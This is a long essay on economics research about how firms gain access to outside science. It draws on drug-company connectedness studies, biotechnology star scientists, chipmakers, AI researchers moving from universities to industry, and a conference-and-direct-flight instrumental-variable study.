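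Knowledge also travelled from companies to universities. Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein did their Nobel Prize-winning work on cholesterol while other researchers were discovering the first effective statins, the drugs that lower it. It is difficult to decide who deserves the credit for AZT, the first drug approved in the United States for treating HIV. A publicly funded researcher first made the compound in the early 1960s while looking for cancer drugs. The drug company Burroughs Wellcome kept it in its library for years, then sent it with a dozen or so other compounds to the NIH for testing against the virus. AZT showed promise in the test, and the company ran the clinical trials. Government scientists later claimed a share in the company's patents, but the courts ruled against them.

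### Comparing ten firms

The statistical part of the work appeared the following year. In *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, Cockburn and Henderson (1998) compared ten major drug companies on their ties to outside science, how they managed their scientists and how productive their research was.

They called a firm's ties to outside science its "connectedness" and measured it by the papers its scientists co-wrote with publicly funded researchers. One version is the percentage of a firm's papers that have a university co-author, so a firm can't raise its score just by publishing more. A large firm with 60 such papers out of 200 scores 30 per cent, while a smaller firm with 20 out of 40 scores 50 per cent.

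Incentives to publish were harder to measure because companies do not disclose why they promote people. Cockburn and Henderson used interviews and other detailed information from inside the ten firms to score how much each firm based promotions on a scientist's reputation among outside scientists. The scores depend on the economists' judgement, but they measure a promotion practice that could not be measured by counting papers.

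Cockburn and Henderson measured productivity by dividing a firm's important patents by its research spending. *Public & Private Spillovers, Location and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (Furman, Kyle and colleagues, 2006), a later study they also worked on, explains a measure of this kind. A patent counts as important if it was granted in at least two of the three main markets (the United States, Japan and the European Union). This excludes inventions that the owner thought worth protecting in only one place. Research spending includes the search for promising compounds but not later development.

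Firms more connected to outside science had a significantly higher number of important patents per research dollar. Cockburn and Henderson later wrote that differences in how effectively the firms drew on outside knowledge corresponded to differences in productivity of as much as 30 per cent. If a poorly connected firm gets 20 important patents from $100 million of research, a firm that is 30 per cent more productive gets 26 from the same budget. If patents rise in proportion to spending, the poorly connected firm would have to spend $130 million to match it, so stronger ties would be worth up to $30 million to that firm. Thirty per cent is the top of the range, and a company shouldn't expect a gain close to that from writing a few more papers with professors.

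Connected firms also tended to give scientists stronger incentives to publish and to employ more star scientists, whom Cockburn and Henderson defined as people who published more than 25 papers in three years. Henderson and Cockburn had earlier studied research programmes at ten large drug companies. In *Measuring Competence?* (1994), they found that differences in the firms' competence explained a significant part of the differences in their productivity. The most productive firms were among those that rewarded scientists for their standing outside the firm. Alfonso Gambardella also found that drug companies that published more in the 1970s and 1980s were relatively more productive.

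Gambardella's result is useful as separate evidence. The two studies by Cockburn and Henderson support each other less than they seem to, because their data on promotion and joint papers came from the same ten firms. The same companies also tended to have connections to outside science, star scientists and incentives to publish, so it is difficult to work out which of these made their research more productive.

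### Judging scientists whose work managers cannot assess

Rewarding scientists for publishing may help a company even if they learn nothing from outsiders. When companies looked for drugs by random screening, a manager could at least count the compounds a chemist had tested. But if a biologist spends two years studying how a protein behaves and finds no drug, the manager may not know whether the problem was hard or the biologist was lazy.

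Cockburn and Henderson argue that outside scientists can help the manager decide. If specialists accept the biologist's papers, cite them and invite her to speak, she is probably doing competent work. The company gets an expert opinion on her at little cost, and she has a reason to work hard even when nobody inside the firm can follow what she is doing. The firm therefore has a reason to encourage publishing even if it gains no access to knowledge, the scientist doesn't want to publish and rivals are unaffected.

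It also suggests that joint papers can help separate the explanations. A manager who wants only an expert opinion can get it from papers that the company's scientists write without outside coauthors, and may prefer those because credit for a joint paper is hard to assign. A manager who wants outside knowledge should care more about collaboration. The correlation between joint papers and productivity therefore fits the access view better, though managers may have had both motives.

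But outside scientists may admire work that is of no use to the company, a concern Gittelman and Kogut raised about biotechnology firms. A drug company that promoted people only for their papers might produce excellent papers but no drugs. In *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research*, Cockburn, Henderson and Scott Stern tested Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's theory that if a firm strongly rewards one of a worker's tasks, the worker will neglect the others unless the firm strongly rewards those too. Consistent with the theory, firms that gave scientists strong incentives to do basic research also tended to give them strong incentives for their other work.

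This is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it makes the comparison of the ten firms harder to interpret. If a company promotes scientists for good papers and also rewards them well for finding drugs, its extra patents may come from the second policy.

### Were connected firms simply better firms?

With only ten firms in the sample, one or two unusual companies could account for much of the correlation. Good research may also attract co-authors, rather than result from working with them. A university biologist who can choose between companies will probably prefer the one with the most interesting compounds and the best equipment and scientists. Cockburn and Henderson hesitated to put much weight on the estimate because they recognised that connectedness was likely to go along with better staff and with management practices they could not observe.

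Economists often deal with this problem by comparing each firm with itself over time. This removes "fixed effects", the permanent differences between firms. The invented figures below show how much difference this can make.

| Firm | Joint papers, first period | Important patents per $100 million, first period | Joint papers, second period | Important patents per $100 million, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
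| A | 40% | 26 | 50% | 27 |
| B | 20% | 20 | 30% | 21 |

In the first period, firm A's share of joint papers is 20 percentage points higher than firm B's, and firm A gets 6 more patents, or 3 for every 10 points. But when each firm raises its own share by 10 points, it gains only 1 patent. So two-thirds of the apparent benefit of joint papers comes from something else about firm A, such as better chemists.

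The 30 per cent figure in Cockburn and Henderson's study comes from comparing different firms, so it could shrink in the same way. But comparing each firm only with itself over time can also hide a real benefit. If a company takes ten years to build good relations with universities and the data cover only a few of those years, its connectedness will hardly change, so a small estimate would be weak evidence that connections don't matter.

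The timing of the gains is a better argument that connections mattered. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999), in *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery*, write that before the late 1970s there was little reason to think science-oriented practices made drug firms much more productive. After that, firms that used them were substantially more productive than firms that didn't. If better management explained the difference, these firms should have been ahead in the earlier period too. If access to outside science explained it, ties to that science should have started to raise productivity when the science became useful, which is roughly what happened. The argument would be stronger if someone had carefully measured the firms' earlier productivity and found no gap.

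Patents are also an imperfect measure of success in drug research. Furman and colleagues report that counts of important patents rise and fall with other measures, such as the number of new drugs that firms apply to test in people. But it takes 12 to 14 years on average to turn a discovery into a drug patients can take, and a patent does not show that the drug will work. Publishing may also lead to more patents without more inventions. A company that wants to publish usually has to apply for a patent first, whereas a secretive company can wait until it knows whether a compound is worth protecting. If open firms patent earlier and more often for this reason, patents per dollar will exaggerate their advantage.

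The industry's later record is another reason not to equate patents with drugs. The average company's share of papers with university co-authors rose from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, as did its number of stars. Yet US approvals of new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) fell from 56 in 1996 to 17 in 2002, even though companies there had roughly doubled their R&D spending since 1995. This doesn't show that connections were useless, because 1996 was an unusually good year, the easiest drugs may already have been found, and poorly connected firms might have done even worse.

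### Public science nearby and rivals nearby

Furman and colleagues looked for the benefits of outside science in another way. They divided the research of large drug companies in the 1980s by therapeutic class, such as heart drugs, and matched it with more than 8 million scientific publication records. They then counted the relevant papers by scientists working within 35 miles of each company's laboratories.

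Companies obtained a larger number of important patents in classes where universities and other public institutions nearby published more relevant papers, but fewer where other companies nearby did. Both patterns were weaker for papers from the rest of the world. The results held when the economists accounted for where firms had started out and how they had organised their research across locations.

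The positive result for public science agrees with the comparison of the ten firms and is based on far more detailed data. It also complicates that comparison. A company with a laboratory next to a good university will probably write more joint papers, but it can also hire the university's graduates and hear its professors speak. Some of the apparent benefit of collaboration may therefore come from being near the university.

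The negative result for rivals suggests that a drug company gains much more from a university's success than from a competitor's. Furman and colleagues offer two explanations. A rival's success may discourage other firms from continuing, or the rival may "fish out the pool" by taking the best discoveries and leaving less for others to find. In a race for patents, a rival's research can reduce what is left to invent, and this loss may outweigh anything the firm learns from it. The formula for absorptive capacity leaves out this loss, because in it rivals' research can only add to a firm's knowledge.

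### Why more firms did not copy the leaders

Competitors were slow to copy science-oriented research, which is surprising if it raised productivity so much. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern followed drug companies from 1980 to 1993 and measured adoption by how much the researchers responsible for discovering drugs also published. They found that companies that published a lot at the start stayed ahead on this measure for more than ten years, although their lead gradually shrank.

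The early leaders had often begun taking part in outside science for reasons unrelated to the productivity gains of the 1980s. In interviews, people in the industry mentioned a company's location, its "taste" for pure science and its leader's vision. Companies that started later had to hire different kinds of scientists, reorganise their laboratories and persuade existing staff to work differently. Lacetera, Cockburn and Henderson (2004), in *Do Firms Change Capabilities by Hiring New People?*, found that hiring star scientists was closely associated with this change.

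What a company sold also affected how fast it adopted the new methods. The methods brought their earliest and largest successes in a few areas, notably drugs for the heart and circulation, so firms that sold drugs in those areas had more reason to adopt them. The share of a firm's sales that came from those areas had an effect separate from the amount. Suppose two companies each sell $500 million of heart drugs a year, but these make up half of the first company's sales and a tenth of the second's. Both have about as much to gain in heart drugs, but the second may move more slowly because the managers of its other divisions have more influence and see less need for change.

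The slow spread of science-oriented research makes it more plausible that firms could miss out on a large gain for years. It also suggests a possible instrument. If some companies had close ties to science in the 1970s by historical accident, an economist could test whether those accidents made their research more productive in the 1980s. But the accidents may have raised productivity in other ways. A location near a university also makes recruiting easier, and a leader with the vision to encourage science may also have been good at choosing projects.

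### Working with universities through a biotechnology firm

Close ties to universities may not help every firm, even if they helped the leading ones. In *Direct and mediated ties to universities*, Belderbos, Gilsing and Suzuki studied 33 large drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan between 1995 and 2002. Some worked directly with universities, while others gained access to university science indirectly, by working with small biotechnology firms that had close university ties.

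They expected the better choice to depend on what they called "scientific absorptive capacity", meaning how well a company had organised its research to understand and use science. The companies' commitment to basic research varied widely. Merck published about 50 per cent more basic research papers per patent than Pfizer, and about ten times as many as Johnson & Johnson.

Direct collaboration with universities did more for companies that were strong in science. Among weaker companies, only indirect ties to universities, through biotechnology firms, were associated with better innovation. Belderbos and colleagues attribute this to the differences between universities and ordinary company laboratories. A firm with little science of its own may ask a professor the wrong question or fail to understand the answer, and the two may disagree about how soon to publish. A biotechnology firm can work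 with both because its founders often come from universities and it makes money by selling to larger companies.

However, the go-between may leave out details that the drug company needs, keep the best knowledge to itself or charge a lot for it. The weaker companies also seemed to benefit less when their biotechnology partners had ties to top universities, perhaps because these companies found the most advanced science hard to use even with help.

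Belderbos and colleagues could not find a suitable instrumental variable, and describe their results as partial correlations. Their data on direct university collaborations were also probably incomplete. Still, the results support a more limited version of Rosenberg's argument. A firm seems to need its own science to benefit from working directly with universities, but a firm without it can get some of the benefit by paying an intermediary. Arora and colleagues assumed something similar when they modelled large companies that buy inventions from start-ups.

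### Chipmakers that learned without doing much basic science

Drug research may be unusual because a discovery about a disease can directly suggest a product. *Basic Research, Applied Research, and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries* (Lim, 2000) compares it with computer chipmaking, which also depends on advanced science.

Lim first used data on papers and patents from 1985 to 1997 to examine whether the firms that did the basic research also produced the inventions. In the drug industry, basic research and innovation were about equally concentrated in a few firms. In semiconductors, basic research was much more concentrated than innovation. To take an invented example, four chipmakers might publish 80 per cent of the industry's basic research but hold only 40 per cent of its patents. Since spillovers were common in the industry, Lim concluded that many chipmakers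 used other people's discoveries without doing much basic research themselves.

This is a problem for the view that every firm in a science-based industry has to do basic research to gain access to outside science, which is the role Rosenberg compared to a ticket. But the similar concentration in the drug industry doesn't prove that drug firms have to. Large drug companies may do more basic research and obtain more patents simply because they do more of everything.

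Lim then traced how chipmakers learned to replace the aluminium wires inside a chip with copper ones. IBM led the change, and other firms relied on outside knowledge, mostly from IBM. Their own earlier research did not fully explain how well they absorbed it. Connections to universities, other companies and research consortia also mattered, and a firm with these connections did not need a laboratory that resembled a university department.

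He explained the difference by the type of knowledge involved. A firm's own R&D helps it absorb knowledge from a scientific discipline, such as chemistry, but other kinds of contact can work better for learning about a particular industrial problem, such as how to lay copper on a chip. IBM was trying to do something new, so it depended on discoveries from the scientific disciplines. The firms that followed could learn more directly from people who had already solved the problem. Connections therefore mattered in both industries, but a chipmaker could form them without contributing seriously to basic science.

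Lim also compared individual researchers at five companies. Among researchers who had published the same number of papers, those with more in basic research journals were less likely to patent at IBM, AT&T and Intel, but tended to have more patents at Merck and DuPont. Chip researchers apparently had to choose between basic science and invention, while in drugs and chemicals the same work could serve both. At Merck and DuPont, publications in basic chemistry were the most closely related to patents.

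However, counting each researcher's patents could miss part of what a company gains from its scientists. A gatekeeper of the kind Cohen and Levinthal described may help colleagues make an invention without being named on the patent. A physicist at Intel with many basic papers and no patents might have been wasting the company's money, or she might have been the reason her engineering colleagues had so many patents.

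## Is access carried by papers or by people? Star scientists and joint appointments

A gatekeeper takes her knowledge and contacts with her when she changes jobs. If a firm's access to outside science depends on a few people like her, the firm can hire them, let them publish if they insist, and keep everyone else's work secret. If access depends on the whole laboratory taking part in science, hiring a few famous scientists will help little unless the firm lets its researchers publish as a general policy.

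### Where biotechnology firms started

Biotechnology is a good case to study because much of the industry grew out of one discovery. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported a basic technique for splicing genes, and for some years few people had mastered it.

Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer looked for those people in GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences. They counted someone as a star scientist if by 1990 she had reported more than 40 sequences or written at least 20 articles reporting them. Only 327 people in the world qualified. They stopped at 1990 because machines later made it much easier to discover large numbers of sequences.

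In a 1998 article, the three found that where and when star scientists were publishing did much to determine where and when American firms entered biotechnology. In *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*, Zucker and Darby (1998) report that the stars they interviewed knew exactly what their discoveries were worth, and either started companies or traded with existing ones. This suggests that firms got access to discoveries through the stars themselves, rather than through leaks to people nearby in seminars and bars.

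Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (1994) helped to separate the two explanations in *Intellectual Capital and the Firm*, a study of Californian firms. They divided university stars into those who had written papers with a firm's scientists and those who had not. Firms with such co-authors did better on products in development, products on sale and employment, while the other stars made little or no difference. Furman and colleagues found that drug companies obtained more patents in fields where nearby universities published more. They did not separate co-authors from other university scientists, so part of the benefit may have come from company and university scientists working together.

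Professors at Japan's national universities could not start firms on the side, so companies sent employees to work in the professors' laboratories. Zucker and Darby found that collaborating with professors helped Japanese firms about as much as it helped American ones, but that the benefits in Japan were much less concentrated around the universities. Apparently a firm could benefit from far away, as long as its own scientists had spent time in the professor's laboratory.

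### How much more successful the connected firms were

In *Commercializing Knowledge*, Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (2001) extended the Californian study to 342 firms across the United States. They estimated how a firm's success varied with the number of papers its employees had written with stars from outside the firm. They assumed that each extra paper multiplies a firm's success by the same factor.

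| Outcome | Average per firm | With one more joint paper | With ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 2.7 | 9% more | 2.4 times as many |
| Products in development | 1.9 | 10% more | 2.6 times as many |
| Products on sale | 3.8 | 6.5% more | 1.9 times as many |

These differences are large, but they rest on very few papers. The study's averages imply that by 1990 all 342 firms together had written only about 96 papers with outside stars, so hardly any firm can have written ten.

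The evidence on stars who worked for the firms themselves is even thinner, because a single firm accounted for 139 of their roughly 170 papers. The study therefore barely tests the strategy of hiring stars. Each of these papers was associated with only 0.4 per cent more patents, but this is weak evidence that employing a star is worth less to firms in general than collaborating with one.

Zucker and colleagues also counted papers that firms wrote with any scientist at 112 leading American research universities. When they included both counts in the analysis, each ordinary joint paper was associated with about 1 per cent more patents, and each joint paper with a star with about 3.4 per cent more. Stars therefore seem to have mattered more than other professors, though much less than the 9 per cent in the table suggests. The estimates for products became unstable because nearly all the papers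 with stars were also in the broader count.

### Why a star's knowledge was hard to get from a paper

Scientists can usually explain a small advance in terms their readers already know, but a breakthrough may need new terms, formulas or even machines before anyone can describe it well. Patent law had to allow for this in biotechnology by letting inventors of new cell lines deposit a sample for later public use, because a written description might not be enough for anyone else to recreate the organism.

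Writing such knowledge down takes time, and Zucker and colleagues argue that the people who could do it often have little reason to. Nobody bothers when a discovery isn't worth much, and the few scientists who understand a valuable one can gain more by using it to make further discoveries than by writing instructions for others. The most valuable techniques may therefore take the longest to reach print in a usable form.

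While a technique is new, people learn it by working with someone who already knows it. Of the scientists who appeared in GenBank for the first time, 81 per cent did so on a paper with an experienced author. The discoverer can keep others out without a patent or deliberate secrecy, because her lab has room for only so many people. Zucker and her colleagues call this "natural excludability".

This advantage doesn't last. According to the abstract of *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, a 1995 paper by Zucker and Darby, star bioscientists had extraordinary value for some 10 to 15 years after 1973. Eventually students could learn the techniques in any reputable graduate programme, and firms could hire those students for ordinary salaries. Access through stars should therefore matter most just after a breakthrough.

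### What joint papers cannot show

The biotechnology studies suggest that firms could buy access by giving professors a stake in the business. In telephone interviews, Armstrong found that the university stars typically owned shares in the firms they worked with and had signed exclusivity agreements. In Rosenberg's account, by contrast, a firm's ticket of admission was its own research, and in Hicks's, firms bartered knowledge for knowledge.

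But the studies don't show that a firm could do this and then forbid publication. They detect a collaboration only when it leads to a paper, so every firm they count as connected had let its scientists publish. They would count a firm that worked closely with a star in secret as unconnected.

Counting joint papers can miss a close tie between a star scientist and a firm. Herbert Boyer, one of the two scientists behind the founding discovery, was a vice-president and director of Genentech, one of the most successful biotechnology companies. Yet he made it a policy never to publish a genetic-sequence discovery with a Genentech employee. Genentech had joint papers with other stars, but a smaller firm whose only star was someone like Boyer would have counted as having no connection to one. His case suggests that a firm can gain access without joint papers, though Genentech was itself active in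 science.

### Did the stars choose firms that would have succeeded anyway?

As with the ten drug companies, the better firms may have attracted the better collaborators. A star in gene splicing who accepted shares in a company could also judge better than most investors which companies would succeed, so firms with stars could outperform others even if the stars contributed nothing.

Zucker and colleagues allowed for some differences between firms, including how long each had worked in biotechnology, whether it used genetic engineering and how much venture capital it had raised. The researchers had no figures for each firm's research spending. A firm that spent more on research could have both produced more patents and had more scientists available to work with professors.

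They had a better answer to the suspicion that successful firms recruit famous scientists for show. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it publishes a prospectus listing its directors and advisers, and a Nobel laureate looks good there. But nearly all the scientists in top management had held those positions since the company was founded, so the firms had not recruited them later to impress investors. Founders choose their companies too, though, and the professor with the most promising idea is the most likely to start one.

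It is also unclear whether ties to firms improved the scientists' own research. Stars who had worked for firms and held patents received about nine times as many citations a year as stars who had done neither, but most of that gap may exist because firms wanted the best people. Zucker and Darby therefore compared the same scientists before, during and after their ties to firms, and found that they published more and received more citations during those ties. This comparison doesn't show whether the firms' money made them more productive or whether they joined firms when their research was going well.

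### Can a few recruits change a laboratory?

Lacetera, Cockburn and Henderson asked whether stars changed the behaviour of scientists already at a firm. They followed 21 large drug companies from 1980 to 1994 and defined a star as anyone who had averaged more than five papers a year over some three-year period. The definition covered 936 people. The average firm hired 3.7 stars a year, and about 91 per cent of those whose previous employer was known came from universities, hospitals and other non-business organisations.

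For each firm, the economists calculated the share of inventors on its patent applications who also published papers at around the same time. They left out the stars, who publish constantly and would raise the share automatically. The share averaged 64 per cent. A firm that hired four more stars in a year had a share about 4 percentage points higher the next year.

Comparing each firm with itself over time gave almost the same estimate, so permanent differences between firms do not explain it. But a new research director might decide both to hire stars and to encourage everyone to publish. Lacetera and colleagues tried to address this by using a firm's income as an instrumental variable, reasoning that a good year lets a firm hire more people without otherwise changing how it does research. The estimate roughly doubled, but in the simplest version it was no longer statistically significant.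 The instrument is also doubtful, because a firm with more money can afford more basic research as well as more stars. The economists acknowledged that they could not settle the question.

They also let the effect of new stars depend on the share of a firm's inventors who had published the year before. Taken literally, the result implies that hiring stars led other inventors to publish more only at firms where more than half of them already did. The estimate is too imprecise to treat one half as a threshold, but it suggests that stars add most where a firm is already open to science. Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro (2016), in *Learning by Hiring*, describe similar evidence that star scientists with unfamiliar expertise can transform the abilities of existing staff, especially where colleagues talk and share knowledge.

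A firm can profit from hiring a star only if she is worth more to it than to other companies. If she is worth $2 million a year to every company, they will bid her salary up to about $2 million and the winner will gain nothing. But if she is worth $3 million to a company whose scientists already publish and attend conferences, and $2 million everywhere else, that company can outbid the others and keep most of the extra million. A general policy of taking part in science may therefore be what makes the hire profitable.

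Each star also published about 6 per cent more papers at firms that employed 10 per cent more stars. However, a firm that makes publishing easy helps more people qualify as stars, which may account for part of this relation. The study also measured publishing rather than drugs, so it cannot show that the changes stars brought made research more productive.

### Professors with two employers

Zucker and colleagues write that most of the university scientists who worked with biotechnology firms "wear two hats", as professors at a university and as leaders or laboratory heads at a firm. A joint appointment makes this formal by giving a researcher a post at both. For a company that wants access, this has an advantage over hiring a professor away from her university, because a professor who stays part-time keeps seeing new students, visitors and unpublished results there.

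AI companies used such arrangements widely in the 2010s. In 2013 Google bought a start-up that had grown out of Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto. Hinton joined Google with two of his graduate students and kept a part-time post at Toronto. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* treats their move as the start of a wider shift of AI research from universities to large technology firms. Later that year Facebook chose Yann LeCun to run its new AI laboratory, and he remained a professor at New York University. When Google DeepMind took over two Oxford start-ups in 2014, three of the founders kept posts at the university.

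Defenders of joint appointments argued that these arrangements gave professors computing power and data that universities could not afford, and kept people in teaching who might otherwise have left. In 2018 the computer scientists Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros argued against them in an essay called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". Facebook wanted some professors to spend 80 per cent of their time at the company and 20 per cent at their university. The three objected that people cannot divide their attention so neatly, and that trying to do so would harm students and universities.

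Star scientists in biotechnology published more while they worked with firms, so a second employer need not damage a professor's research. But those studies did not measure what happened to the professor's students. A professor who spends one day a week at the university and has ten doctoral students can give each of them less than an hour, even if she does nothing else that day. The company also loses something if she no longer has time to hear what the students are working on.

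Two of the best-known joint appointments have since ended. Hinton left Google in 2023, and LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start his own firm, while keeping his professorship. Others continue. Yejin Choi, for example, has posts at Stanford and at the chipmaker Nvidia. Secrecy makes such appointments harder to sustain, because a professor who cannot discuss four-fifths of her work has little to exchange with colleagues, and her students cannot build on research they are not allowed to see.

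### Academics who leave altogether

Many AI researchers move to companies outright. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found that AI talent shifted heavily to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these firms more strongly than a move to a university job. Companies can use published papers to decide whom to hire, so the roles of papers and people are hard to separate here. But the researchers had already written these papers, and a company can read them without publishing any of its own.

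Companies have hired away the researchers universities would most like to keep. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, report from that study that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations.

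The figure comes from a model based on nearly seven million papers, and it combines the effects of youth and citations. It is also relative, so if one in 1,000 of the veterans moved each year, one in ten of the young stars would, and most of the stars would still be at a university a year later.

After moving to companies, researchers tended to produce less novel and less influential work. One possible explanation is that academics bring fresh ideas to a company and then gradually lose touch with the community that supplied them. If so, a firm relying on people for access to research would have to keep hiring new ones. But the companies may also have set them to work on products or kept their best results secret. Published papers alone can't show whether a researcher has run out of ideas or isn't allowed to publish them.

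A firm that gets its access through people can also lose it quickly. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.ai, a chatbot company, in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of its founders and a former Google researcher. He left again in June 2026, for OpenAI, and within days John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Google's shares fell by more than 5 per cent the following Monday. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, attributes the drop to the departures. Neither man has publicly said why he left. Kahn doubts that money was the main reason and thinks Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which plans to do more biology.

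These moves were between companies, so they may have brought a rival's know-how more than access to university science. Jumper is the more interesting case because DeepMind had already published the method and code behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure system he helped create. Anthropic could read about it without hiring him, but he can add what the papers leave out, such as his judgement of which problems in biology are ready for AI and his contacts among the biologists working on them.

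Schneier and Sanders think companies overrate such hires, because large teams do most of the important work in modern science. They say AlphaFold, for example, depended on a strong institution. Larger teams do write more influential papers, but this doesn't show that their leaders are replaceable, since a good leader may be the reason a large team works well. Still, Anthropic hired one member of the team, while Google kept those who stayed. Many of the biologists who worked with DeepMind may follow Jumper if they did so mainly because they knew him, but they have less reason to leave if they came because its papers and software were useful to them.

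## Does doing research speed up a firm's use of new science? Evidence from patents and conferences

Cohen and Levinthal thought that doing basic research helps a firm exploit other people's discoveries quickly. If they are right, firms that take part in science should start using a new finding sooner than firms that only read about it. Even a year's head start can matter in a race for a patent.

### How long a finding takes to reach the market

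Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 major American firms about the new products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives estimated that, without academic research from the previous 15 years, the firms could not have developed about 11 per cent of the products and 9 per cent of the processes, or would have needed at least another year to do so. These innovations were launched or first used an average of seven years after the last academic finding they required. The average was 4.2 years for instruments, 7.0 for information processing and 8.8 for drugs.

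The true average is probably longer, because Mansfield counted only research less than 15 years old. That limit would exclude Tagamet and Prozac, which went on sale about 30 years after the discoveries behind them. Some executives could give only approximate dates.

Firms' scientists seem to take up academic work well before their employers sell anything based on it. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) measured how long scientific papers took to be cited and found that the most common delay between universities and firms averaged about three years. Much of Mansfield's seven years was therefore probably spent developing and testing products. Doing research should help a firm most in noticing and understanding a finding, though scientists who understand it well may also develop it faster.

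In Mansfield's data, a firm with $10 billion in annual sales took about 3.4 years longer to use new science than one with $1 billion. Rosenberg expected mainly large, established firms to do basic research, so having a laboratory evidently doesn't guarantee speed. Firms that spent a larger share of their sales revenue on R&D had more products that depended on recent academic research, and Mansfield thought this was partly because they followed that research more closely. But differences in R&D spending explained only about a tenth of the variation between firms, and the spending figures included development as well as research.

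Mansfield (1998) updated *Academic research and industrial innovation* with data for 1986 to 1994 and found that the delay had fallen significantly. Large American companies were publishing fewer top scientific papers over the same period, so industry as a whole could speed up while they did less science. Universities and start-ups may have been doing more of the preparation. To find out whether research makes a particular firm faster at using new science, we need to compare firms.

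### Are firms that do research quicker?

Fabrizio (2009) made this comparison for drug and biotechnology firms in *Absorptive capacity and the search for innovation*. She argued that firms that do basic research and collaborate with university scientists have better access to university research, so they can search for inventions more effectively. Her results supported this for both the timing and the quality of the firms' inventions. Basic research and collaboration also seemed to reinforce each other, which suggests that a firm can't simply replace its own research with university partners. Belderbos and colleagues similarly found that direct collaboration helped drug companies more if they were already strong in science.

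One way to measure how quickly a firm uses new science is by the age of the knowledge its patents cite. Suppose two firms apply for patents in 2005. The first firm's patent cites papers from 2001 and 2003, which were three years old on average. The second firm's cites papers from 1995 and 1999, which were eight years old on average. If the two inventions are of the same kind, the first firm seems to be using science five years sooner. Otherwise, it may just work in a newer field, where there are no old papers to cite.

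A firm may also be early to use a discovery because it made the discovery itself. Leten, Kelchtermans and Belderbos, in *How Does Basic Research Improve Innovation Performance in the World's Major Pharmaceutical Firms?*, distinguish two ways a drug company's basic research can improve its inventions. It can help the company build on outside science, or it can produce the inventions directly. Only the first is a ticket of admission in Rosenberg's sense. Better-run firms may also do more research, find better partners and move faster, as in Cockburn and Henderson's comparison of ten drug companies. A more convincing test would use discoveries made outside the firm and vary only whether the firm came into contact with those discoveries.

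### Following papers to conferences

Baruffaldi and Poege (2024), in *Like Stars*, came close to such a test by studying computer science conferences. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and most organisers require at least one author of each paper to attend. The proceedings therefore show which firms and scientists were in the same place.

Between 1996 and 2010, about nine in ten of these conferences included a paper with a company author. A tenth of the firms accounted for roughly 90 per cent of company papers and sponsorships. IBM took part in 2,603 conferences, while the average firm took part in about nine. Companies supplied a larger share of the papers at the top-ranked conferences than elsewhere, and their papers there received about 40 per cent more citations than the average paper. The access view predicts this pattern, though it would also make sense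 for a firm that mainly wanted to recruit good scientists.

For each conference a firm took part in, Baruffaldi and Poege chose up to two others that the firm did not take part in, from the same year and subfield and of similar size and quality. Facebook, for example, took part in the 2009 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Vancouver. The comparison conferences were one on artificial intelligence in Pasadena and one on computer vision in Kyoto. They could then test whether Facebook's patents over the next five years were more likely to cite a paper from Vancouver than one from Pasadena or Kyoto.

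The study covered 3,826 firms, 5,163 conferences and more than 345,000 papers, which made 7.6 million pairs of a firm and a paper. The firm later cited the paper in a patent in only 0.17 per cent of these pairs, or 17 in 10,000. Being at the same conference was associated with an increase of 0.12 percentage points, or 12 in 10,000. Since the average of 17 includes pairs that shared a conference and pairs that didn't, the rate was roughly 24 in 10,000 for those that did and 12 in 10,000 for those that didn't.

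This comparison accounted for whether the firm had cited the authors before and how closely the paper resembled the firm's own research. But a team might have gone to Vancouver because its members already knew people at Facebook, or because their paper was especially useful to the company. In either case, Facebook might have cited the paper even if the team had presented it elsewhere.

### Direct flights as a lottery

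Ideally, a lottery would decide which papers went to Facebook's conference. Baruffaldi and Poege used airline routes instead. Researchers are more likely to present at a conference they can fly to directly, but whether there is a direct flight from London to Vancouver should be unrelated to how useful a London team's paper is to Facebook. The direct flight is therefore an instrumental variable, like the free gym pass.

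As with the gym passes, not everyone responds to a direct flight. One London team presented in Pasadena even though it could have flown directly to Vancouver. On average, a direct flight raised the chance that a paper appeared at the firm's conference by 6.9 percentage points. If direct flights became available for 100,000 pairings of a firm with a paper, about 6,900 more papers would appear at the firm's conference. By Baruffaldi and Poege's estimates, the firms would then cite about 21 more papers. Dividing 21 by 6,900 gives 0.30 per cent, so sharing a conference added about 30 citations per 10,000 papers, rather than 12.

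The instrument would fail if direct flights affected citations other than through conference attendance. For example, a city with good connections to Vancouver may also have good connections to California, so its researchers could easily visit Facebook without going to a conference. Baruffaldi and Poege allowed for lasting links between each firm and each region where authors worked, and for yearly changes within each firm and each region. About 80 per cent of the conferences moved from one year to the next, so a team could have a direct flight one year and not the next. When they also allowed for yearly changes in the link between each firm and region, such as a new route from London to California, the estimate rose to 43 per 10,000.

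The flights affect where other scientists go, but the firm still chooses which conferences to attend. Facebook may have chosen NeurIPS because its engineers already followed it closely. If so, they might have read the papers without going.

### Why the second estimate is larger

The estimate more than doubled with the instrument, although economists often expect an instrument to reduce an estimate by removing the effect of existing connections. Baruffaldi and Poege suggest three reasons for the increase.

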